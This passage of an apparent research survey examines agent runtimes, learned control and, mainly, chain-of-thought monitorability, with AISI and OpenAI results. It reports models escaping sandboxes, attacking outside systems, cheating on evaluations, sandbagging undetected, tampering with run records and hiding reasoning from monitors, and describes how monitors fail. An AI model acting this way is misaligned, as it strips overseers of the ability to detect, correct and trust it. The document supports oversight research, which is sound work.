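The size of Chimera's advantage is much less certain. Every figure in the table comes from a single run of one simulated shop with one random seed. The designs also seem to have had different instructions. Akarlar says in one place that Chimera's prompt asked for long-term profit and trust while the model alone was told to pursue volume or margins, but in another that the prompts were the same. If they differed, that could explain part of the gap under the two biased instructions. Chimera's forecasting component had also trained on 25,000 simulated episodes, while the model alone had no such experience of the shop, so the result may show the value of a good forecast more than that of a hybrid design. The tests also used GPT-4o, an old model, and a current one might not need a rule to stop it selling below cost.

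Akarlar also checked the Guardian using TLA+, a language for specifying systems. The check explored 174 million states and found no violation, but it considered only four possible price changes and six advertising budgets each week. It shows that the limits hold as written, but doesn't test whether they are the right limits. None of the limits protected customer trust, which fell by 10% under the margin instruction even though the Guardian was in place and no limit was violated.

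The study's forecasting component has a setting for how many dollars a gain in customer trust is worth, so a manager can in principle adjust the agent's priorities without rewriting its prompt. Raising the value should increase trust and probably reduce profit. Akarlar tried five values. The middle one gave the lowest profit and the lowest trust, and the lowest one gave the second-highest trust. Each value was run only once, so this could be luck. A manager can easily read and change the setting, but these results are no evidence that changing it steers the agent as intended.

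### What the agent remembers

Memory can also follow a written rule or the model's own judgment. A common written rule is truncation, which drops the oldest messages once the record reaches a certain length. Anyone can predict which messages the agent will lose, but these may include the most important one. The alternative is compaction, which replaces old messages with a summary. A summary can keep the important message, but only if the model judges it to be important. If the invoice agent's summary leaves out that a supplier's last bill is in dispute, the agent may pay that bill.

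Recent evidence about memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model, released in September 2026, in two runtimes. The neutral runtime is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

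| Reasoning effort | Neutral runtime | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were therefore 62.7% and 99.9%. The higher score cost about $19,000 to achieve, and the lower one $26,000. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved in both runtimes, and the effort setting mattered far less. A plausible explanation is that in the neutral runtime, the model spends much of its effort working out again what it had already understood.

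OpenAI had described the same problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official runtime at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see what it had done but not why. The runtime also truncated the record at 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

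OpenAI's context management contains no knowledge of the games. It stores what the model has worked out, which is the hard part, so the software doesn't deserve all the credit for the difference between the neutral runtime's score and 99.9%. The headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* comes close to giving it all the credit. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made a similar distinction when he responded to OpenAI's July results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out runtimes built to solve the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as the settings and cost are clear.

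The 62.7% also depends on the runtime. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, so a runtime that removes it makes them work under unfamiliar conditions. There may be no single answer to how much of the score is due to the model, because the model learned to work with a particular kind of memory. The neutral score is better for comparing companies' models, and TNW notes that the fair comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%. The 99.9% score is the relevant figure for judging what Astra can do in use, including anything dangerous.

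The comparison also can't show whether retained reasoning or compaction helped, because both companies tested the two together and neither published a score with only one of them. It doesn't measure how much performance is lost by making memory readable, either. The neutral runtime kept short notes, while the other also kept the private reasoning, so the runtimes differed in how much the model could remember as well as in whether outsiders could read it. Until someone runs a fairer test, with the same reasoning kept as readable text in one runtime and in its private form in the other, the 37-point gap shouldn't be treated as the performance lost to transparency.

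Programs can be a more useful form of readable memory than notes. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a runtime where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat, a third to predict where the patrols would move and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. In effect, it built its own symbolic planner for the game, and an overseer could read and test the code. But nobody had written those rules beforehand, so the overseer would have to inspect them again for every game.

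### When the agent stops

Whether a learned stopping rule is better than a written one depends on what information it uses. Suppose 90% of the invoices that need a search have a matching order, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the order if it exists. A search costs $1 and finding the order saves $5 of the clerk's time, so another search is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 20%. After three failures that chance is about 26%, and after four it is 18%, so the agent should stop after four failed searches. This rule depends only on the number of failures, so a counter in the runtime can apply it as well as any model.

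The model can do better than the counter if it uses information the counter doesn't track. If the first search returns a message that the supplier has cancelled the order, a model that reads it can stop at once, while the counter allows three more pointless searches. But the model can also misread the message and stop too early, or report that it has finished when it hasn't.

These rules can work together. The research agent that Gertler and colleagues use as an example stops when it has answered the questions, but the runtime also stops it at a limit on time or steps. The limit guarantees that the agent will stop, but a separate check is needed to confirm that it has done the job.

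### How training moves control into the model

Developers increasingly teach models to use tools by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, calling tools as it goes, and software gives the attempt a reward. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and scores attempt i by how its reward r_i compares with the others:

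A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model attempts the same invoice four times, and the database times out each time. In two attempts the model tries again and succeeds, for a reward of 1. In the other two it gives up and receives 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the successful attempts score +1 and the others −1. Training makes what the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and what it wrote in the others less likely. After many such tasks, the model tends to retry after a timeout, although nobody wrote a rule for this. It learns in the same way when to use a tool and when to stop. It may also pick up irrelevant habits, because training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including a needless extra search.

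How much control moves into the network depends partly on what the reward measures. *ToolRL* (Qian et al., 2025) rewarded a model for writing calls in the right format and for matching the tool names, parameter names and values of a reference call. Performance improved by 17% over the original models and by 15% over models trained only on examples. Here people still specify what a good call looks like, though the network learns to make one.

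*ReTool* (Feng et al., 2025) left more to the model, letting it run code while solving maths problems and rewarding only the final answer. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 67% on a competition exam after 400 training steps, compared with 40% after 1,080 steps for the same approach without code. The trained model also learned to correct its own code when it failed to run, which a designer would otherwise have to arrange in the runtime. Because the comparison model could not run code, the experiment shows only that learning to use a tool beats having no tool. It did not test whether learned control beats a good written rule for when to use one. The exam is also small, and competition maths is very different from a week of office work.

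More recent training covers longer and messier work. Bin and colleagues cite CLI-Gym, Endless Terminals and TermiGen, which use command-line tasks directly for training or testing. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly use interactive environments to train models to plan, verify their work and recover from errors. Neither survey separates the improvement that comes from moving control out of code and into the model from the improvement that comes from more training on relevant tasks.

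Overseers can predict and change a coded rule more easily than a learned one. If the runtime contains a rule to retry twice and then call the clerk, a manager can read it and know what will happen after every timeout. If the model has learned this behavior instead, the manager can only watch what it does. To be 95% confident that the model fails to call the clerk in fewer than 1% of cases, the company would need about 300 test cases without a failure, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. It would need to repeat the tests after each update to the model, and the result would hold only for timeouts like those in the tests. Changing the behavior would take more training or new instructions, which the model may not always follow.

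*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* adds that training on outcomes weakens the influence of human text. A model that mostly imitates people tends to follow procedures that people recognise, while one that learns from rewards may find a shortcut that people wouldn't think of, including one that exploits a gap in the reward or in the runtime's checks. For example, if the reward counts invoices marked as paid, the model may learn to mark them without paying them. Limits in the runtime can reduce the harm, but they can't give the model the right goal.

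The same paper predicts that absorbing control will make agents less sensitive to their runtime. The evidence for this is mixed at best. An agent that learns to recover from unhelpful error messages should depend less on good ones. But Liu and Han note that a model can do much worse outside the runtime it trained with, and Astra's scores show something similar for memory. A model may absorb the conventions of one runtime and then depend on them more than before.

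### Whether control will keep moving inward

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will continue to shift into models unless people deliberately resist it. One reason it gives is that companies may increasingly sell a model and its runtime as one product, so that the boundary between them still exists but customers can no longer see or adjust it. OpenAI's context management fits this description fairly well. Any customer can switch it on, but ARC Prize could not see the reasoning it preserved.

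Much current work seems instead to favor making plans, memory and stopping rules explicit. Bin and colleagues find that designers of command-line agents now treat the workspace, recovery, approval rules and context management as explicit parts of the design. Guo and colleagues describe one project that writes the runtime's logic as editable text and another that searches automatically for better runtime settings. Gertler and colleagues want a standard eight-component record of each runtime, including its rules for planning and stopping, its memory and its retries. This would at least let an auditor see which rules were in force when something went wrong.

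The two trends are compatible because they mostly affect different functions. Tool choice, recovery and the decision to finish early all benefit from judgment, and mistakes in them are often recoverable, so developers have good reason to train them into the model. Permissions, isolation and spending limits are for when the model's judgment fails, and a model that has only learned to respect a limit may also learn when to ignore it. Gertler and colleagues make a similar point about instruction files, which are readable but which the model can disregard, so any check that has to happen can't be left to the model.

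Some evidence suggests that the outer controls still matter with very capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised other organisations' systems. Gertler and colleagues report that OpenAI later built a test of how often its models attack systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the runtime and instructions OpenAI uses in its products, compared with its research set-up. This is the company's own preliminary result from one test. The test didn't separate the effect of the runtime from that of the instructions, so some of the improvement may have depended on the model following its instructions.

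A runtime can be explicit even if no person wrote it or has read it. If software searches through thousands of settings and keeps whichever scores best, the result is readable, but nobody chose it for reasons they could explain. Coding agents already write parts of their own runtimes. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to change files, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. Each edit is in plain code and might look like a reasonable improvement by itself. An overseer would have to review the edits together, using a copy of the record that the agent could not edit, to notice that the agent had removed its own limits.

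## Reasoning and messages: readable text or hidden states

When an agent edits its own runtime, the log shows what changed but often not why. The reason may appear in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. If that text includes "the approval step keeps failing, so I'll switch it off", an overseer doesn't have to guess the motive from the code.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an automated monitor to read the chain of thought along with other evidence and flag anything suspicious. The runtime then blocks the action, substitutes a safer one or sends the case for review. Because the reasoning comes before the tool call, the runtime can hold a payment before any money moves. The paper cites models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, and one that wrote "I'm transferring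 money because the website instructed me to". Its contributors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations, agreed that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way was real but might not last.

### Text as working memory

The argument for expecting useful text starts from the transformer architecture, which nearly all current language models use. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and information moves from lower layers to higher ones. A later token can draw on what the lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but a result from a high layer can get back to a low layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token.

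This limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, where each step depends on the one before. With L layers and n written tokens, the longest such sequence is roughly

L without writing, and n × L with writing

A model with 100 layers can therefore take about 100 dependent steps without writing anything, however long the prompt is, and about 100,000 if it first writes 1,000 tokens. Suppose the invoice agent has to reconcile a 40-line invoice with three partial deliveries and an earlier credit. If that takes more dependent steps than the model has layers, the model has to write some intermediate results as text.

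Korbak and colleagues also claim that people can normally understand this text. They expect it to be readable because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do. The network's structure creates the need to write but doesn't guarantee readability, since a model could in principle use words with private meanings.

Models also write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the necessity to do so. Either can help a monitor, but the propensity can disappear when training changes or when the model learns that someone is reading. Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed to the success of monitoring up to 2025.

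### Necessary, faithful and monitorable

Three properties are easy to confuse but need separate tests: whether the model needs this text, whether the text shows what the model is doing, and whether a monitor will catch the model misbehaving.

Text is *necessary* if the model can't do the task without it. Testers can check this by forbidding written reasoning and seeing whether performance collapses. Text is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Testers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or plant something that influences the answer and see whether it appears in the reasoning. Text is *monitorable* if a monitor can use it to identify the behaviour an overseer cares about. Testers can measure this with planted deviations, as they can for transparency in general.

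Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test with discouraging results, in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions in April 2025. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers then rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for them.

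Those percentages may understate how informative the reasoning was, because an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may still contain steps that lead to the answer. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were faithful by other measures.

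Monitoring can succeed even if faithfulness is low, because a monitor doesn't need the whole story. Suppose a harmful plan takes k steps, and the model reveals its purpose at each step with probability p, independently. The chance that it does so at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.25 and ten steps, the chance is about 94%, so a model that reveals its purpose only a quarter of the time would still usually give away a long plan. But this result depends mostly on the assumption that the steps are independent. If whatever hides the purpose in one step hides it in all of them, the chance stays at 25% even over ten steps.

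A model's need to reason in text is a limited safeguard, because the model may need text for only part of a task. The invoice agent might have to write out its reconciliation of 40 lines but be able to decide to pay a forged invoice without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on hard tasks, the visible reasoning could be harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network. They think the most severe harms, such as sustained sabotage, will probably require reasoning that is itself difficult, but they leave the question open. As agents get more authority, more harmful actions become easy, such as deleting a database when the agent already has permission.

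How monitorable the text needs to be also depends on what happens after a monitor flags a run. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs involve misbehaviour, and the monitor catches eight of them but also flags 2% of the harmless runs. It raises about 208 flags, of which only eight are correct. If the runtime simply reruns each flagged task, the false alarms add about 2% to the computing bill. If a clerk has to review every flag, they will see about 25 false alarms for each correct one, and the experiments on complacency suggest they will start to review the flags less carefully.

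### When the text misleads the monitor

A monitor may miss more violations when it can read an agent's chain of thought, even though it could ignore the extra text. Exame reports one such result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a simulated security exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. As a monitor, it missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

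OpenAI did not publish the number of records or an explanation, so the result is a warning rather than a general estimate. One plausible reason is that the reasoning made the violation sound justified. Another possibility, raised by AISI, is that models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. In other experiments, presented at a machine-learning conference, the reasoning exposed some problems that a monitor reading only actions had missed.

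A sensible precaution would be to have one monitor evaluate the actions before receiving any reasoning, and a second evaluate the actions and reasoning together. If either flags an action, the runtime holds it. This would catch at least as many violations as the better monitor alone, but raise more false alarms.

Models often write no useful reasoning. In July 2026, AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and found that all five sometimes cheated, for example by looking up answers online. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), some models wrote almost no reasoning at the step AISI flagged. When testers asked afterwards, the models identified their own conduct as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in training. Some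 models wrote about whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. In those cases the text was readable and apparently honest, so a monitor could have used it, but writing it did not restrain the model.

### How much models control what they write

Monitoring is safer if models can't easily change their reasoning on request. CoT-Control, a test suite that researchers at OpenAI and three universities released in March 2026, measures this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as a genetics question that the model must reason through without using the word "chromosome". The score is the share of cases in which the model complies. A low score is better for monitoring because it suggests that the model has little deliberate control over its reasoning text.

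Thirteen reasoning models did badly at controlling their own reasoning. The lowest score was 0.1%, for DeepSeek R1, but published accounts disagree about the highest. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, gives about 15.4%. The Decoder also reports that most models scored below 10%, which makes the disagreement less important, and that the same models followed comparable instructions 38% to 69% of the time in their final answers. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it, remarked on the slip and then used it four more times.

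Control was weaker on harder tasks and in longer reasoning. It also fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks whether the final answer is right. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. At the time, OpenAI called the results encouraging.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, gives scores for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking, because that score was for reasoning about 10,000 characters long, and length makes a large difference. For the shorter reasoning, the score rose about 36-fold in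 two model generations.

A model with this kind of control doesn't necessarily use it, but an overseer can infer less from its clean record. Harmless-looking text from GPT-5.5 Thinking was decent evidence of harmless reasoning, because the model could hardly have made harmful reasoning look harmless. The same text from Astra is weaker evidence.

Training can also reward a model for leaving things out of its reasoning. Suppose developers give a coding model one point if its tests pass and subtract one point whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, an honest failure scores zero, cheating and mentioning it scores zero, and cheating without mentioning it scores one. A penalty meant to discourage cheating therefore encourages the model to hide it. Korbak and colleagues warn about this direct pressure on the reasoning and about indirect pressure. For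 instance, if developers reward only answers that look good to a human rater, the habit of looking good may spread to the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

### Reasoning that never becomes words

The discussion so far applies to models that have to turn their intermediate results into words. Engineers can remove that requirement by feeding a network's internal states directly back into it, a method researchers call latent reasoning.

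Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known early example. An ordinary model uses the vector from its last layer to choose a token, which becomes its next input. Coconut skips the choice and uses the vector itself as the next input, so an overseer has nothing to read until the model goes back to writing words. A token, as calculated earlier, carries at most about 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, although a network won't use all of it. The vector can also represent several options at once, whereas a word commits the model to one. In the original experiments, on the small model GPT-2, Coconut did worse than written reasoning on school maths but better on a logic task that required searching among alternatives.

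Recurrent depth, also called looping, is a milder change. The network sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one and runs the same layers again before it writes the next token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that a model that runs its 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. A model that runs L layers r times per token can take about r × L dependent steps between tokens. Unlike Coconut, it still writes a token after those r runs, so the unwritten reasoning between tokens has a fixed limit.

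Kahn (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* that OpenAI had used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's public statements are narrower. Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI executive, wrote in September that "the depth of the computation graph" in its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the notation above, r × L for Astra is at most about twice that for GPT-4, which would make Astra very different from a model that can reason indefinitely without writing.

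Pachocki's figure is reassuring about Astra's architecture, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do with that architecture. Depth limits how much a network can reason without writing, but networks with the same number of layers can use them more or less efficiently, and earlier models may have been well short of their limits. Finding out how much reasoning has become hidden requires measuring what the model can do without writing.

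It also follows that a ban on looping would not remove the concern, because a conventional model with 200 layers has the same unwritten depth per token as a 100-layer model that runs its layers twice. Looping provides that depth with fewer parameters, which is a reason to expect more of it.

### What OpenAI says about Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview doesn't discuss Astra's architecture or attribute the decline to it. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

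The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability fell in two kinds of tests. In non-adversarial tests, OpenAI did nothing to influence what the model revealed. In adversarial tests, it gave the model an incentive to avoid detection. During the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without the monitor detecting it, and it sometimes carried out certain sabotage tasks undetected. Financial Express adds that the model sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it about the monitor, and that some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

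OpenAI gives three reasons not to read too much into this. The most worrying results come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text, which suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. And Astra seems to behave better than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

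The third of these is hard to interpret because a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning will raise fewer flags if the model reveals less, even if its conduct hasn't changed. Let m be the rate of misconduct and s the share of it that the monitor detects. Ignoring false alarms, the flag rate is m × s, so halving either one halves the flag rate. OpenAI's other alignment evaluations also favour Astra, so better behaviour is a reasonable explanation, but the flag count alone can't distinguish it from weaker detection. An independent check would be to plant known violations in the same tasks and measure s directly.

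Astra's reasoning remains informative in some settings. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Financial Express, Astra often acknowledged the limits of its task in its reasoning before exceeding them, and it did so far less often once testers stated that anything not listed was off limits. A reader of those transcripts could have seen that Astra had identified the limits and that a clearer instruction might help.

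OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the system card's finding that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value soon where it matters, but the tests don't establish that.

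### OpenAI's study of causes

If looping explained the whole decline, developers could reverse it by changing one design choice. On 10 November 2026, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues reported on four possible causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*: pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data written by other models. They measured how each affected two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control its chain of thought when asked. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the study covered changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

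They found that models reason better without text when the base model has lower perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token probability p_i at each of n positions, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictors have lower perplexity. Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought.

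The perplexity result is the most awkward for anyone hoping to preserve monitoring. Developers have worked to lower perplexity since before chatbots existed, and almost every improvement in pretraining lowers it. Even if a company declined to use looping, its models could still do more reasoning internally each year because they were better trained. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

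The result about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with CoT-Control, in which control fell sharply during such training. Both may be right, since "reinforcement learning" covers many kinds of training. Rewarding only correct answers to maths problems doesn't reward a model for following instructions about its style of reasoning. Training on a mixture of tasks that reward close attention to instructions could make the reasoning more controllable. If so, developers could choose training that leaves it less controllable, which would be good news.

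Wang, Pachocki and colleagues stress that both measures are indirect. Performance without text shows how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, and controllability shows how far it could reshape what it does write. Neither counts the misbehaviour that a monitor missed. Инк reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. A rise in either measure is therefore a reason to test monitors again, but it doesn't show how much worse they have become.

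### AISI's measurements

Three weeks later, AISI published a broader set of measurements from its pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The figures below come from *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技.

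To measure unwritten reasoning, the institute gave models maths problems and did not let them write any working. It rated each problem by its estimate of how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed about six. These ratings are rough, and a problem that takes a student 40 minutes may suit a network unusually well. But rough estimates alone can't easily explain an increase of more than sixfold, which is also much larger than the factor of two in Pachocki's statement about depth. The two figures measure different things, so the depth figure can't be used to determine how much Astra can reason without writing.

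AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. This is consistent with CoT-Control's finding about length and suggests that long tasks will remain easier to monitor than short ones. AISI tested models only when they were explicitly told to omit something, and it has no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use.

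In a further test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions, not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model in the tests, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, did so in 32%.

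The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused at the same rate in this sandbox, undetected escapes made up about 16% of runs there (0.36 × 0.45). The institute also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complicated actions. The test is still relevant to what to do if written reasoning becomes less useful, because the obvious fallback is to watch what agents do, and monitors that watch only actions also seem to be getting less reliable.

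The same tests raise doubts about testing itself. In one of them, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Exame describes a November OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions. If models write differently when they think they are being tested, a monitor's test scores may not carry over to ordinary work. However, overseers know about this problem largely because the models wrote down their suspicions.

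Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网科技. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of its internal work. Their reasoning stayed transparent in those cases, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. So the chain of thought was still useful in real incidents, even when agents interfered with other records.

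AISI thinks monitoring is still worthwhile, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Messages between models

Many agents now consist of several models that pass work to one another. In the invoice example, one model might read the documents and another decide what to pay. If they communicate in text, both an overseer and the runtime can read each message.

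In one respect, text passed between models is better for oversight than text within a model. A model's chain of thought is only part of what carries over from one token to the next, because the network can also use internal states from earlier in the same conversation. When two separate models are connected only by text, everything the second receives from the first is in the message, even if the message is hard to interpret. A person can also edit the message. If the document reader writes "supplier has changed banks", a clerk can replace that with "bank details unconfirmed" before it reaches the payment model.

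Agents can instead pass internal states. As a transformer reads, it stores two vectors for each token at each layer, a key and a value, in a key-value cache, and uses them to look up relevant information when it processes later tokens. When models exchange text, the sender has to write the message one token at a time, and the receiver has to read it and build its own cache. If the sender passes its cache instead, the receiver can directly use the sender's internal representation of the documents. Two copies of the same model can share a cache almost unchanged, but different models need a trained component to translate between their caches.

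The potential saving in time is large, but it depends on the connection. Consider a model with 32 layers whose keys and values each have 1,024 numbers, stored in two bytes each. Its cache takes up

32 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 131 kilobytes per token

A 1,000-token message would be about 4 kilobytes as text and 131 megabytes as a cache. At 50 tokens a second, the sender needs 20 seconds to write the text. Sending the cache takes about a tenth of a second over a 10-gigabit link inside a data centre, but more than 10 seconds over a 100-megabit office connection. Cache sharing is therefore most attractive where one company runs all the models on neighbouring machines, which is also where outsiders are least likely to see the messages.

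Comparing cache exchange only with a single model overstates the accuracy lost by using readable text. Suppose one model alone scores 60%, two models that exchange text score 66%, and two that exchange caches score 69%. The caches beat the single model by nine points, but six of those come from having a second model, so using text loses only three. Cache-to-Cache, a 2025 paper on translating one model's cache for another, reported a larger accuracy gain over single models than over text exchange. It also reported that cache exchange was at least twice as fast as text.

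Even the gain over text may be only partly due to giving up readability, because a cache holds everything the sender represented about the documents, while a short message holds only what the sender chose to include. A fairer test would let the receiver read the same documents and give both designs the same amount of computation.

Developers could ask the sender to write a text summary as well as pass the cache, but the summary would only describe the message. If the clerk corrects the summary to "bank details unconfirmed", the payment model may still act on the forged details in the cache. A concept bottleneck with a side channel has the same weakness. Some robots already pass messages in a similar form, as learned vectors sent from a planner to a controller.

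Models that handle payments can share caches while they interpret documents, as long as each payment must still go through a strict tool call with an approved supplier number. This limits the damage because the overseer can no longer see why the agent chose a payment but still controls which payments are possible.

### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

Earlier comparisons held the budget equal and measured lost performance. With chains of thought, it is often more natural to hold performance equal and measure the extra computing the readable version needs, which OpenAI researchers call the monitorability tax. Инк reports their finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computation.

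A rough calculation shows how a smaller model can use more computation and take longer than a larger one. Producing a token takes about two operations for each of a model's N parameters, so a response of n tokens takes around 2Nn operations. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters solves a task in 2,000 tokens, and one with 100 billion needs 12,000. The small model uses 1.5 times as much computation. If it writes 150 tokens a second and the large one writes 50, the small model takes 80 seconds, twice as long as the large one.

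For some work, the extra time and computation would matter little. An invoice can wait another 40 seconds, and the computation may cost less than a single mistaken payment. The burden would be much heavier for a system that answers millions of questions a day, or for a developer whose customers compare response times. Extra computation is also enough only when a smaller model can use it to match the larger one. On tasks that only the most capable models can do, the developer has to give up performance, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

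But greater capability doesn't always mean lower monitorability. The small and large models above are equally capable but differ in how easily an overseer can follow them. In CoT-Control, training with verifiable rewards improved reasoning while making it less controllable, which is the better combination for an overseer. DERWENT was newer than Mythos 5.2 but escaped undetected less often. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines whether this kind of reinforcement learning can make reasoning more monitorable without being designed to, and treats monitorability and reasoning ability as separate outcomes. The downward trend in the newest models still holds, but these cases suggest that part of the decline comes from particular choices rather than from capability itself.

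Developers could make monitorability one criterion for those choices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests in an issue brief that a developer might reject an algorithmic change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training, and explaining in the system card any decision to deploy an architecture without readable reasoning. They also propose research on hybrids that do some of their reasoning in hidden states and keep the rest visible. A hybrid might limit how much computation happens between written tokens. It would be useful only if the parts of the reasoning that matter for safety were in the visible part, which designers would have to test.

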